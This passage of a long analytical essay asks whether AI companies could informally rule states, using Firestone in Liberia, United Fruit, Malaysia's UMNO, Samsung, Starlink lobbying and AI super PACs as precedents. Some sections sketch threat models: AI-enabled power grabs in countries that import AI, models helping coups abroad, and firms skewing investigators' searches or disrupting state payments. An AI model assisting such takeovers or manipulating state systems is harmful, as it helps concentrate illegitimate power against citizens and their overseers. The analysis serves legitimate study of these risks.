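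A firm could probably become a national power through personal ties, but so far the leadership has been able to destroy such firms once it decided to. The leadership could replace an insurer, but an AI firm might be harder to remove if the party's own corruption investigators relied on its systems to search bank records and messages, because the firm could leave its friends out of the results. Xi might also be slow to act against a firm if, as Kaire suggests, he was using new AI wealth to weaken older elites.

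### A less disciplined party in Malaysia

Malaysia's United Malays National Organisation (UMNO) led every government from independence in 1957 until 2018. Malaysia held contested elections, so it was not strictly a single-party state, but UMNO controlled appointments and many valuable contracts. Candidates for party posts needed money to win over delegates, and rival factions had their own business backers. A businessman refused by one leader could therefore try another, as Kang expects in a divided state.

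Even so, businessmen favoured by UMNO could lose their companies. Halim Saad ran Renong, a conglomerate that grew out of the party's own businesses and whose affiliate built Malaysia's main motorway. The 1997 Asian financial crisis left the group deep in debt, and the government took it over in 2001.

The financier Jho Low held no official post but went further than Halim. He had great influence over 1MDB, a state investment fund that Prime Minister Najib Razak oversaw, and American prosecutors say that Low and others diverted more than $4.5 billion from it. When the scandal broke in 2015, Najib replaced the attorney general and dismissed his own deputy, who had criticised him, and most of the party stood by him. Voters removed UMNO from government in 2018, and the courts later convicted Najib. If an AI firm gained a similar hold over the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, Chinese citizens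 could not vote those leaders out.

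## Can a foreign firm run a weak state?

China's leaders could destroy Anbang, and Malaysian voters could remove the party that had protected Jho Low. A weak state may have nobody with that kind of power over a large foreign company. Firestone in Liberia and United Fruit in Central America are the best-known examples. Both companies were American, and much of their power depended on whether the US government backed them.

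### Firestone's terms in Liberia

Liberia was deep in debt long before Firestone arrived. Gardner (2022), in *The Costs of Foreign Capital*, traces the debt to a British loan of £100,000 in 1871, of which the government received less than half. The government stopped paying in 1874 and stayed in default for 24 years, fearing that Britain or France would use the debt as an excuse to take over the country. Under a new loan in 1912, an American official collected Liberia's customs duties with British, French and German colleagues. The US government then offered a $5 million loan, but Congress refused to approve it in 1922. The State Department turned instead to the tyre maker Harvey Firestone, who wanted a source of rubber outside the British Empire.

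In agreements completed in 1926, Firestone got the right to lease up to a million acres in Liberia for 99 years at an annual rent of six cents an acre, or $60,000 at most. A million acres was about a tenth of the country's arable land, according to ProPublica's *A Century of Blood, Sweat and Profits*. The rent was higher per acre at Mount Barclay, an existing plantation, where Firestone paid $6,000 a year for 1,500 acres, or $4 an acre. The State Department's *Agreement Number 1 Between the Government of Liberia and the Firestone Plantations* (1925), which sets out the Mount Barclay lease, also required a 1% tax on the value of rubber shipped but exempted the company from almost every other tax.

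The land came with a loan of up to $5 million from a Firestone subsidiary, the Finance Corporation of America, for 40 years at 7% interest. Liberia had owed about $2 million, nearly 90% of it at 5% or less, according to Liberia Past and Present's *The Firestone loan*. Liberia now needed the subsidiary's written consent to borrow from anyone else, so it could no longer play one lender off against another.

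The loan gave foreigners a large part in running the government's finances but much less in its other work.

| State function | Who controlled it after 1926 |
|---|---|
| Customs and internal taxes | An American financial adviser, with five officials to organise collection |
| Budget | The government, in consultation with the adviser |
| Spending | The government, with a foreign auditor watching |
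| New borrowing | The government, but only with the lender's consent |
| Army | Liberian commanders, with four American officers as advisers |
| Disputes with Firestone | Liberian courts at first, then outside arbitration |
| Laws and foreign policy | The president and the legislature |

This follows Gardner's account, except for the point about the lender's consent. Liberia Past and Present goes further, saying that the adviser had to approve the budget every year. In 1930 a Liberian newspaper asked whether the adviser had become the real Secretary of the Treasury.

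But the US president designated the adviser, who was not Firestone's employee, and the conditions of the loan largely copied those of the government loan that Congress had rejected. In the State Department's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Chargé in Liberia (Wharton)*, Joseph Grew wrote that the department would recommend Sidney De la Rue for the post, who already ran Liberia's customs under the 1912 loan. Firestone's hold on Liberia's finances therefore depended on men chosen in Washington. Many were not very effective. Gardner mentions illness, alcoholism and nervous breakdowns among the advisers, whose salaries Liberia had to pay.

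Firestone got these terms mostly by threatening to leave. During the negotiations, his agent cabled that a threat to withdraw and a message from the State Department had alarmed the Liberian government and changed the president's attitude to the loan. When Liberia later asked for amendments, Firestone ordered back equipment that was already on its way. He eventually agreed to limit the loan's first claim to customs duties and a head tax, but it could still draw on other revenue if these fell short.

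### What happened when Liberia stopped paying

Rubber trees take years to produce rubber, and its price was very low in the early 1930s. In December 1932 Liberia suspended payments on the loan, which Time's *Mr. Mitchell & Mr. Barclay* put at $2.25 million. At 7%, the interest alone came to $157,500 a year, more than twice the highest rent Firestone could have owed for its million acres. Washington did not recognise President Edwin Barclay's government, and the two sides had to communicate through the French.

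Harvey Firestone wanted the US Navy to send a cruiser to Monrovia to enforce his claims. The State Department "quite properly refused" every such request, department official Hugh Cumming wrote in *Memorandum by Mr. Hugh S. Cumming, Jr.* President Roosevelt instead sent a general, Winship, to negotiate. In May 1933 the lender offered to reduce the interest, Winship reported in *The Special Commissioner for Liberia (Winship) to the Secretary of State*.

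Liberia held out for nearly two more years. It rejected a League of Nations plan that would have put foreign advisers in its government, and it signed a new agreement with the lender in March 1935. According to Time's *Wound Unsalted*, an American diplomat had proposed cutting the interest from 7% to 5% in return for promises of reform, with American recognition as part of the deal. On $2.25 million, the lower rate would have saved Liberia $45,000 a year. The country paid off the debt in 1951.

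Foreign officials could supervise Liberia's tax collectors, but they could not stop its legislature from suspending payments on the debt. By then Firestone also had plantations it could not move, so its threat to leave had lost much of its force, as the obsolescing bargain predicts. Liberia did not seize the plantations, because it needed the jobs and the exports. By the test of informal rule, Firestone lost the dispute that mattered most to it, but its influence over public finance outlasted several presidents, unlike the Guptas' influence in South Africa.

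The state later collapsed, leaving Firestone with no working government to protect it. During the civil war in the early 1990s, the warlord Charles Taylor controlled the area around the plantation. Firestone agreed in 1992 to pay taxes to his rebel government, and over the next year it gave him more than $2.3 million in cash, cheques and food, according to Longreads' *The Moment Firestone Teamed Up with a Warlord* (2014). American diplomats had warned the company about the risks. The present concession, renegotiated after the war, covers about 119,000 acres and runs until 2041, according to OpenLandContracts.

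### United Fruit in Guatemala and Honduras

United Fruit, which grew bananas for the American market, had more to withhold than Firestone. Guatemala's President Manuel Estrada Cabrera, in office from 1898 to 1920, invited the company to build railways, telegraph lines and ports, according to Visualizing the Americas' *Destroying Democracy*. It came to control the main railway and the country's chief Atlantic port, so coffee growers and other exporters depended on it to move their crops. The dictator Jorge Ubico gave the company another 99-year contract in 1936, with generous tax exemptions. By the early 1950s it owned more than 550,000 acres in Guatemala, according to The Wire's *Before Venezuela's Oil, There Were Guatemala's Bananas*.

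Honduras gave banana companies land in return for laying railway track. The companies built lines to their plantations and the coast, but never to the capital, Tegucigalpa. In 1911 Honduras was negotiating an American bank loan that would have let foreign officials collect its customs duties. Samuel Zemurray, a banana trader, expected to lose his tax privileges, so he financed an armed expedition by a former president, Manuel Bonilla, even though the US State Department favoured the loan. Bonilla regained the presidency and gave Zemurray land and tax exemptions. Zemurray later sold his company to United Fruit and eventually ran United Fruit himself.

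A firm with money and a local ally could therefore bring down a weak government without help from its home government. Zemurray needed only a small force, because the Honduran army was small and Bonilla already had supporters. But Zemurray did not rule Honduras afterwards. Until he sold his company to United Fruit, the two firms were rivals and backed competing politicians, as business factions did under UMNO in Malaysia.

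### The 1954 coup in Guatemala

Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, introduced a land reform in 1952 to give uncultivated land to poor peasants. United Fruit lost a great deal of land because it had left much of its property unplanted. The government offered about $600,000 in compensation, based on the low value the company had declared to avoid taxes, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004). The State Department demanded nearly $16 million on the company's behalf.

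In June 1954 the CIA organised an invasion by Guatemalan exiles under Colonel Carlos Castillo Armas. The force was small, but the Guatemalan army would not fight for Árbenz, and he resigned on 27 June. The new government soon returned the company's land.

Historians disagree about United Fruit's role in the Guatemalan coup. As Kirkland summarises the debate, Jim Handy attributes the coup mostly to forces inside Guatemala. Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, in *Bitter Fruit*, argue that the United States acted mainly to protect United Fruit's investments. Piero Gleijeses, in *Shattered Hope*, denies that there was one "convenient villain". The Foreign Service Journal reports that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and his brother Allen, who ran the CIA, owned shares in the company, but finds no proof that the company helped organise or carry out the coup.

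The company tried to influence opinion in the United States. Its public relations adviser, Edward Bernays, left 53 boxes of papers on his work for it, which, according to Globeistan's *Watch out for the top banana*, show how he helped to topple Árbenz. The papers are good evidence of what he tried to do, but weaker evidence that he changed the minds of officials who already saw communists behind Árbenz. Those officials might have acted even if no American had owned land in Guatemala.

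United Fruit may have wanted the 1954 coup in Guatemala as much as anyone, but it could not have carried it out without the American government. In 1953 the company and the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo had reportedly supplied weapons and money for an uprising in the Guatemalan town of Salamá. The CIA was not involved, and the uprising failed. For the coup the next year, the American government provided aircraft, a radio campaign and the implied threat of sending its own troops, none of which the company could have provided.

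Five days after Árbenz resigned, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade. The company settled in 1958 and agreed to create a competitor out of part of its own business. In 1975 American securities regulators exposed a $1.25 million bribe that the company, by then called United Brands, had paid Honduran officials for a lower tax on banana exports. The Honduran army removed the president soon afterwards.

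The US government acted for its own reasons in each case. In the 1930s it refused to enforce Firestone's claims because it did not want a quarrel over a small African debt. In the 1950s, fearing communism, it overthrew a government that had taken United Fruit's land. It then broke up part of United Fruit under competition law, which applied to companies regardless of how they behaved abroad. A firm that plans to control a foreign government with help from home therefore has to keep persuading its home government as officials change.

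### What AI firms have offered small governments

AI firms now make agreements directly with governments. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it would put its Grok chatbot into more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over two years, for more than a million pupils (xAI, 2025). The system is supposed to follow the national curriculum and adjust to each child's pace, and the company and the government plan to develop new teaching methods and datasets together. President Nayib Bukele called his country "a testbed for innovation".

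The announcement does not state the price, who would own the pupils' data, or what would happen if the government wanted to change supplier. These terms would largely determine how dependent the schools became on xAI. If teachers kept their own lesson plans and pupils' records stayed in a common format, El Salvador could replace Grok during a school holiday. Even if it could not, xAI would influence what children learn, but not the police or the budget.

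El Salvador is also not a weak state in the sense used here. Bukele controls the legislature and has imprisoned tens of thousands of people in a campaign against gangs. His record on technology suggests that he can also change course. The Associated Press' *El Salvador teams up with Elon Musk's xAI* (2025) notes that the country made bitcoin legal tender in 2021. But the International Monetary Fund had more influence over Bukele than bitcoin's promoters did, and in early 2025 El Salvador met the conditions of an IMF loan by no longer requiring businesses to accept the currency.

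OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. It offered to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT for public services, in coordination with the US government. OpenAI also expected partner countries to invest in its American data centres. A country like Liberia could not afford to take part. The first partners included the United Arab Emirates and Norway, which have money and several possible suppliers, so the programme has mostly reached governments that are relatively hard to capture.

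Albania appears to have gone furthest in giving AI a formal office. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system, Diella, as a minister and said it would take over decisions on public contracts to prevent bribery. Albania's own information technology agency built Diella with help from Microsoft, using an OpenAI model. The title is mostly symbolic, because a presidential decree made Rama responsible for the system. If Diella did decide who won contracts, the power would belong to whoever wrote its instructions and chose the documents it was given. At present those people work for the Albanian government. A supplier could gain influence over the decisions if the agency could no longer test the model or explain its decisions to losing bidders.

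### American pressure for Starlink

Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, is a better example of pressure on poor governments. ProPublica reported in May 2025, based on interviews and internal documents, that American diplomats under President Trump had intervened on Starlink's behalf in Gambia and at least four other developing countries.

Gambia's communications minister, Lamin Jabbi, had been slow to approve Starlink's licence. In February 2025 the US ambassador, Sharon Cromer, visited him and listed American aid projects under review, including $25 million for the electricity system. Jabbi's deputy, Hassan Jallow, took this as a veiled threat. In March both men met Starlink executives in Washington, and Jallow recalled one saying, "We want our license now." The meeting ended without agreement. That same day Cromer wrote to Gambia's president asking him to help Starlink get the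 approvals.

Gambia is one of the poorest countries in the world, yet Jabbi, one of its ministers, had resisted the American government for months and still had not given in when ProPublica published its account. He may not have been acting only for the public. Local telecommunications companies saw him as an ally against Starlink, and their industry provided at least a fifth of the country's tax revenue. A foreign company in a weak state may therefore meet resistance from local businesses that already have influence.

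Lesotho gave Starlink a licence after Trump imposed a 50% tariff on the country's exports, and its officials said they hoped this would help reduce the tariff. Another company complained that Starlink was exempt from rules that applied to its competitors. Bangladesh also approved Starlink. The American embassy there had begun lobbying for the company under President Biden, so some of the lobbying was ordinary commercial diplomacy.

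Starlink could not have imposed a tariff or stopped an electricity project itself. Its leverage came from Washington. Musk had spent at least $288 million on the 2024 election and then held a powerful White House post, though the White House said he had nothing to do with deals involving Starlink. The State Department also had its own reason to help, because it wanted Starlink to beat Chinese competitors. Even so, political influence at home can be far more useful to a firm than anything it could buy in Gambia, since US embassies can press dozens of governments at once. The firm may lose all of that influence if its owner quarrels with the president, as Musk found when he fell out with Trump a few weeks later.

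A licence to sell internet access also does not give Starlink control of the state. None of the five governments is known to have let Starlink decide anything outside telecommunications.

### Will AI power grabs begin in countries that import AI?

In 2026 some people who worry about AI and concentrated power argued that the first power grabs using AI would happen in countries that import the technology, not in Washington or Beijing. They reasoned that a developing country may come to rely on foreign models in its economy, media and army, and then be unable to switch or correct what they do. Laws and company rules in the country where a model is made mostly protect people there, so a model that refuses to help with a coup in Washington might still help with one elsewhere.

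A foreign government or AI company could then support a small local group in return for minerals, market access or political loyalty. Methods that worked in one country would spread to others, and eventually to the countries that developed the models. The argument's precedents include United Fruit and the Chinese company Huawei. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians helped officials in Uganda and Zambia track political opponents, which Huawei denied.

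The strongest part of the argument is that the defenders are weak. A government as poor as Liberia's would struggle to hire even a few people able to inspect a leading model. Zemurray's expedition also shows that a small, well-funded group can topple a weak government. AI might help such a group watch army officers or flood a capital with false news.

But these states have little that an AI firm needs. They have few data centres, few paying customers and almost no role in making chips. Suppose a firm with Anthropic's revenue could secretly extract 5% of the Liberian government's revenue, or $50 million a year. If exposure cost the firm 1% of its sales elsewhere, or about $350 million, a one-in-seven chance of exposure each year would cancel the gain, even without prosecution at home. The calculation would be different for a mining company with access to AI, a firm close to bankruptcy, or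 a foreign government that wanted a military base rather than profit.

Importing countries can also choose between American and Chinese suppliers, or use open-weight models if someone will host them. Liberia had far less choice in 1926, because the American government loan had failed and it feared Britain and France. Firestone then used the consent clause to limit Liberia's choice further. An AI contract that barred a ministry from using a second supplier would have a similar effect, and a poor government might accept such a contract in return for free service. American diplomats could also put pressure on governments that considered a Chinese supplier, as they did on governments that hesitated over Starlink.

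Governments in the weakest states control little, so an AI firm can rule through their ministries only where the ministries' orders reach people. A firm that ran the tax database in Somalia would have power over the people listed in it, but not over traders who pay a local militia instead. In Liberia in 1992, no computer system could have protected Firestone from Charles Taylor's soldiers.

If the reports about Huawei are right, the technicians helped officials who were already in power stay there, and those officials could have bought similar help elsewhere, so the cases don't show a firm taking over a state. Early power grabs using AI may well follow this pattern, with a foreign company supplying the tools and a president or general benefiting most. For the company to rule informally, it would need to do more than supply such help, and it would probably need a different kind of country.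 The most likely candidate is a small state that works well enough to run its payroll, tax and identity records through one company's models, but can't easily cancel the contract because it relies on that company's home government for aid or defence.

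## What does Samsung show about a dominant firm in a democracy?

South Korea is probably the closest example of a capable democracy that depends heavily on one business. It has competitive elections, independent courts and an efficient civil service. Samsung is a family-controlled group whose main company, Samsung Electronics, is the world's largest maker of memory chips. South Koreans sometimes call their country the "Republic of Samsung". Courts have convicted two successive heads of the group, and presidents have pardoned both. But Samsung has also lost important disputes with elected governments.

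### Exports, shares and taxes

Samsung Electronics exported $200.9 billion of goods between July 2025 and June 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics wins record $200b export award amid AI memory boom* (2026). In May 2026, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok said the company accounted for 22.8% of South Korea's exports and 26% of its stock market, according to The Telegraph India's *South Korea races to pursue every option to prevent labour strikes*.

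The stock market figure changes quickly. In late June another South Korean chipmaker, SK hynix, overtook Samsung in market value, according to International Business Times' *5 Top KOSPI Stocks Investors Are Watching Right Now in 2026* (2026). dpa-AFX's *Aktien Seoul* reports that by early November share prices had fallen by almost half from their peak and Samsung was ahead again, at about $800 billion to SK hynix's $600 billion.

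The industry minister put Samsung's revenue at about 12.5% of GDP. This comparison makes the company look bigger than it is, because revenue includes what Samsung pays suppliers and the sales of its foreign factories, while GDP counts only value added inside the country.

Samsung's direct share of taxes is much smaller. According to the newspaper Segye Ilbo, it paid 2.84 trillion won in corporate tax in 2025, less than 1% of that year's 373.9 trillion won of national tax. In the first half of 2026 it paid 3.99 trillion won, or 1.8% of national tax for the period. But tax payments lag behind profits. Analysts quoted in The Korea Times' *Semiconductor boom puts Korea on track for record high tax revenue* (2026) expected Samsung and SK hynix together to pay at least 50 trillion won in August. That would be about a tenth of the 478.6 trillion won the government expected to collect in 2026, according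 to The Korea Times' *Tax revenue estimated to hit record high in 2026 on chip boom* (2026).

The state's income therefore rises and falls with the chip market. When the market slumped, corporate tax from all companies fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 62.5 trillion in 2024. The government now plans a fund to save part of the windfall from good years (The Korea Times, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*, 2026). The finance ministry would then have less to fear from a bad year at Samsung.

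### When the state could break a conglomerate

The government once had much more power over Samsung. After seizing control in a 1961 coup, Park Chung-hee arrested leading businessmen and nationalised the commercial banks, including large holdings belonging to Samsung's founder, Lee Byung-chul. Officials then decided who received loans, often at interest rates below inflation.

Cheap loans made the conglomerates, or chaebol, grow fast, but they also made them easy to destroy. Suppose a group has 100 billion won of its owners' money and 500 billion won of bank loans, half of which fall due within a year. The 250 billion won falling due is more than twice what the owners put in, so if the banks refuse to renew those loans, the group goes bankrupt even with profitable factories.

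Samsung gave way to both of South Korea's military rulers. In 1966 customs officers caught one of its companies smuggling saccharin, and Lee handed a majority stake in that company to the state. In 1980 the regime of Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, forced Samsung to give its television channel to the state broadcaster.

The Kukje group, the country's seventh-largest conglomerate, fared worse. Its chairman, Yang Chung-mo, had given less than other tycoons to the causes Chun raised money for. In February 1985 Kukje's main bank stopped honouring its cheques, and the government announced that it would break up the group. Other conglomerates took over its companies. Kukje's heavy debt gave the government an excuse, but other heavily indebted groups survived. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1993 that the break-up had been unconstitutional, too late for Yang to get his companies back.

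Mass protests in 1987 forced South Korea's regime to accept direct presidential elections. Presidents now needed campaign money, and each could serve only one five-year term, whereas the Lee family has run Samsung since 1938. In the 1990s the government opened the financial system, which let the conglomerates borrow abroad and from their own finance companies. *The Changing Arena of Power Contestation Between the State and Chaebols* (Seng, 2017) describes the conglomerates as weaker than the state under authoritarian rule but as major political actors since then.

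The government regained some of its power after the 1997 financial crisis because it had to rescue the banks. It let Daewoo, one of the largest groups, collapse in 1999. Samsung Electronics survived, reduced its debts and began to fund most of its investment from profits. After that, no minister could have brought Samsung down by cutting off its bank credit, as Chun did to Kukje.

### A father's two pardons

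The state still had prosecutors and courts. In 1996 a court found Lee Kun-hee, the son of Samsung's founder, guilty of bribing a former president, Roh Tae-woo. The judges suspended his two-year sentence, and President Kim Young-sam pardoned him the next year.

In 2007 Samsung's former chief lawyer, Kim Yong-chul, claimed that the group kept secret funds and used them to bribe officials. A special prosecutor found about 4.5 trillion won that Lee Kun-hee had hidden in accounts under other people's names, and charged him with tax evasion and breach of trust, but not with bribery. The courts gave him another suspended sentence and a large fine. In December 2009 President Lee Myung-bak pardoned him alone, saying South Korea needed his help, as a member of the International Olympic Committee, to win the right to host the 2018 Winter Olympics. Three months later Lee Kun-hee was running Samsung Electronics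 again.

### The 2015 merger and the fall of a president

Lee's son, Lee Jae-yong, had to secure control of the group before his father died. He owned 23% of one Samsung company, Cheil Industries, but no shares in another, Samsung C&T, which held about 4% of Samsung Electronics. In 2015 the two companies proposed to merge, with C&T's shareholders receiving 0.35 of a Cheil share for each share they owned. The lower this ratio, the more of the merged company Lee Jae-yong would own. At 0.35 he got about 16.5%, while a one-for-one exchange would have given him about 11%.

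Elliott Management, an American investment fund, opposed the merger as unfair to C&T's other shareholders. The merger needed two-thirds of the votes cast and got just under 70%. The National Pension Service, which invests South Koreans' pension money, owned about 11% of C&T and voted in favour. If it had voted against, support would have been about 56%. The courts later imprisoned a former health minister, Moon Hyung-pyo, for pressing the pension service to approve the merger.

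Park Geun-hye, the daughter of Park Chung-hee, was president at the time. Samsung paid for horses for the daughter of Park's friend Choi Soon-sil and gave money to organisations that Choi controlled. When journalists exposed Choi's influence in autumn 2016, huge crowds protested every week. Parliament impeached Park in December by 234 votes to 56, and the Constitutional Court removed her from office in March 2017.

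That August a court sentenced Lee Jae-yong to five years for bribery and other crimes. An appeal court treated him partly as a victim of the president's pressure, halved the sentence and suspended it, so he left prison in February 2018 after almost a year. The Supreme Court then ordered a retrial, which sent him back to prison in January 2021 with a sentence of two and a half years. The government paroled him that August, after he had spent about 18 months in prison in total, and President Yoon Suk Yeol pardoned him in August 2022, citing the economy.

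Prosecutors also charged Lee with manipulating share prices and accounts to bring about the merger. The courts acquitted him of all 19 original counts in 2024 and of 23 counts on appeal, according to *Samsung chief acquitted in final ruling over 2015 merger*. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in July 2025, according to AP's *South Korea's top court upholds acquittal of Samsung's Lee* (2025). This doesn't contradict his conviction for bribing the president for help in taking over the group, because the judges in the merger case decided that prosecutors had failed to prove the merger itself unlawful.

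### Was Samsung too important to punish?

Presidents justified these pardons by citing the economy and the Olympics, reasons that would never apply to an ordinary criminal. A report by the OECD (2018), an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists pardons for corrupt executives among the practices that turned the public against the conglomerates. *The changing dynamics of state–business relations* (You, 2021) goes further, arguing that the Choi scandal "exposed the ugly features of state capture".

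But presidents also pardoned the heads of SK and Hyundai Motor, and Park herself in December 2021, so the pardons may reflect leniency towards powerful people in general. Samsung Electronics also made record profits in 2017, when Lee was in prison for most of the year, so presidents may have overestimated how much the economy depended on him, or used the economy as an excuse.

The bribery case is also poor evidence that Samsung controlled the government. President Park asked for money for her friend, and a firm in full control would hardly have needed to bribe her. Samsung wanted the pension fund's votes and Park could influence them, so each had something to offer the other. Park also spent longer in prison, nearly five years compared with Lee's 18 months.

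The second reading, that Samsung influenced the state without ruling it, therefore fits better. Parliament, prosecutors, judges and protesters all acted against the interests of the president or the group, and Samsung couldn't stop them. But no court reversed the merger, and Lee still has what he wanted most, control of Samsung.

### Which disputes Samsung won and lost

Criminal cases show what happens to Samsung's leaders, but to judge whether the company rules informally, we have to look at policy. The policy disputes below are among the most important since democratisation.

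| Dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Permission to make cars, 1994 | Samsung won after the trade ministry first refused |
| Pension fund's vote, 2015 | Samsung won |
| Limits on its insurer's shareholdings, 2014–2024 | Samsung won, as the bills lapsed in three parliaments |
| Tax credits for chip factories, 2023 | Chipmakers won more than the finance ministry had wanted to give |
| Company law, 2025–26 | Samsung and other conglomerates lost |
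| Stronger union rights, 2025 | Samsung and other employers lost |
| Strikes over shares of profit, 2026 | Mixed |

Samsung got permission to make cars after it promised to build its factory in Busan, President Kim Young-sam's political base. The business failed within a few years. In December 2022, parliament agreed to the finance ministry's preferred tax credit of 8% for large companies building chip factories, but President Yoon ordered a review and the rate rose to 15%. In this case a firm's wishes prevailed over a ministry's, but Yoon may simply have agreed with the chipmakers, since the United States and other countries were subsidising their competitors.

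The insurance rule matters more to the Lee family. An insurer may hold shares in affiliated companies worth no more than 3% of its assets, but the law values those shares at their purchase price. Samsung Life bought most of its roughly 8% stake in Samsung Electronics decades ago for about half a trillion won, and the stake is now worth many times the limit. If the law used market prices, Samsung Life would have to sell most of the stake, and the family would lose much of its control over Samsung Electronics.

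The company law reforms are Samsung's clearest defeat. Parliament passed an early version in March 2025, but the acting president vetoed it. Lee Jae-myung, who is unrelated to Samsung's Lees, won the presidency in June, and parliament passed the reform in July despite objections from business groups. Directors must now consider shareholders' interests as well as the company's. Under the old law, C&T's directors could argue that the 2015 exchange ratio did not harm the company, even if its outside shareholders lost money.

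A second reform, in August 2025, made large listed companies allow cumulative voting, in which shareholders can put all their votes on one candidate for the board. If there are *n* seats, a group of shareholders can be sure of one when its share of the votes is greater than

1 / (*n* + 1)

When five seats are up for election, just over a sixth of the votes is enough to fill one of them, whereas an owner with 51% could fill all five if each seat were voted on separately. A third reform, in early 2026, required companies to cancel most of the shares they hold in themselves. In 2015, Samsung C&T had sold such shares to a friendly company, which then voted for the merger.

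Politicians may have been willing to confront the conglomerates partly because many voters have savings invested in them. Samsung Electronics has about 4.6 million shareholders, according to The Korea Herald's *Emergency arbitration unavoidable if Samsung strike occurs*, and most of them gain from rules that protect outside investors against the controlling family.

### The strike of May 2026

A threatened strike showed how much the government feared a stoppage at Samsung. Unions wanted 15% of operating profit for bonuses and planned to stop work for 18 days from 21 May 2026. The Bank of Korea estimated that the strike could take half a percentage point off the year's economic growth, according to DT Next's *Samsung strike could cut South Korean economy by 0.5 pc point*. Ministers considered emergency arbitration, which suspends a strike for 30 days. Governments had used it only four times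 since 1963.

The industry minister also told Samsung to "offer reasonable compensation". Hours before the deadline, Samsung agreed to remove its cap on bonuses and set aside 10.5% of profits for staff in the chip division (Liu and Seo, 2026, *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company*). The workers had threatened a stoppage, and the government's fear of one had helped them.

In September the government moved to stop unions from striking for a fixed share of profits. The labour minister said the May strike at Samsung could have been illegal under the new guidance (Lim, 2026, *Samsung's profit-sharing strike could have been illegal under new guidance*). The guidance gave employers a useful protection, though Samsung had already conceded the bonuses. Employers were still waiting for other favours, including looser labour rules for a planned chip-making region, which the minister had said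 in August were not yet final (Jung, 2026, *Labor minister says chip megacluster deregulation plan still not finalized*).

Samsung has repeatedly got its way against at least part of the government, and its influence, unlike the Guptas', has outlasted several presidents. But its victories mostly concern its own taxes, ownership and workers. There is no comparable record of Samsung deciding defence policy, relations with North Korea or the choice of judges. Its influence is too narrow for informal rule, and the company law reforms suggest that a determined majority in parliament can overrule Samsung even on matters close to the family's interests.

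### What would differ with an AI firm

A democracy that relied on one AI firm would probably also hesitate to punish the firm's leaders. Samsung's record suggests that separating the executives from the company would partly remedy this. Prosecutors could send Lee to prison because the factories kept running without him, and an AI firm might likewise keep running without its founder once its systems were established. But if ministers believed that only the founder could keep the firm's researchers together, they would have more reason to pardon him.

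The two kinds of dependence otherwise differ. Samsung sells most of its chips abroad and doesn't run the South Korean state's operations. If its factories stopped, the government would lose tax revenue over the following months, but civil servants could still pay pensions the next morning. An AI firm whose models processed those pensions could disrupt payments within hours. It would also have influence in every field where ministries used its systems, whereas Samsung has little to withhold from the foreign ministry or the courts.

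Samsung also depends on customers it can't control. The Bank of Korea found that Korea's chip exports increasingly rely on American technology companies' spending on AI (Im, 2026, *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens*). An AI firm with the government as its main customer would have fewer outsiders to please, but it would lose more if the government switched suppliers.

Investigators who relied on the firm's own systems could also lose their independence, as they could in China. In 2019, South Korean prosecutors found computer servers hidden under the floor of a Samsung factory and could search them without Samsung's help.

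Finally, South Korean courts can reach Samsung's founding family, head office and most advanced factories, but they probably could not reach a foreign AI company's executives and models.

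## How much American policy can AI money buy?

South Korea has banned political donations by companies since 2004, but in the United States companies and their owners may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Two rival networks with money from AI executives and investors spent about $117 million on the 2026 congressional midterms. Anthropic takes in that much in roughly 29 hours, so AI companies could afford far more. But the network that wanted lighter regulation has so far got very little from Congress. Companies have done better with the White House, and on technical questions that few voters follow.

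### Four legal channels

Lobbyists ask officials directly for what a company wants. In 13 of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held in early 2024, experts named this advocacy as one of the most important channels of influence on AI policy. It includes private meetings, dinners and panels. One interviewee said politicians feel that refusing to meet a lobbyist looks like a snub. The number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, and industry hired 85% of them. Many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

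Super PACs are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or plan their advertising with them. In 2026 one person could give a candidate only $3,500 per election but a super PAC $25 million. Experts in only four of the interviews considered donations and gifts an important channel of influence, but the interviews took place before the first big AI super PAC launched in August 2025.

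People also move between companies and government. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. This may be a coincidence, and the interviewees disagreed about how much such moves matter. Some expected these moves to matter more once there were rules to enforce, because companies would want to hire the officials who wrote those rules and use their contacts.

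The fourth channel is expert advice. One interviewee compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating the military about its own statistics. Economic forecasts can be similarly hard to dispute. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Almost all of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A congressional office with a few overworked staff would struggle to check it.

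None of these channels requires a bribe, which may help explain why the United States ranks worse on Kaufmann's index of capture than on corruption. But companies can use these channels without controlling policy. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none, and only three discussed rules designed to keep out competitors.

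Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 examples in 100 articles about four events: the European Union's negotiations on its AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common were arguments that regulation is unnecessary or stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of existing law. These counts reflect what companies tried and what journalists noticed, but they don't measure how often a government changed its policy as a result. An argument against a regulation may also sometimes be correct.

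### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, the first AI super PAC network, wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Public First, which launched a few months later to oppose it, wants stricter rules. NDTV Profit reported how much each had spent and how the congressional candidates it backed did.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei; other supporters of AI safety |
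| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 or 42 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

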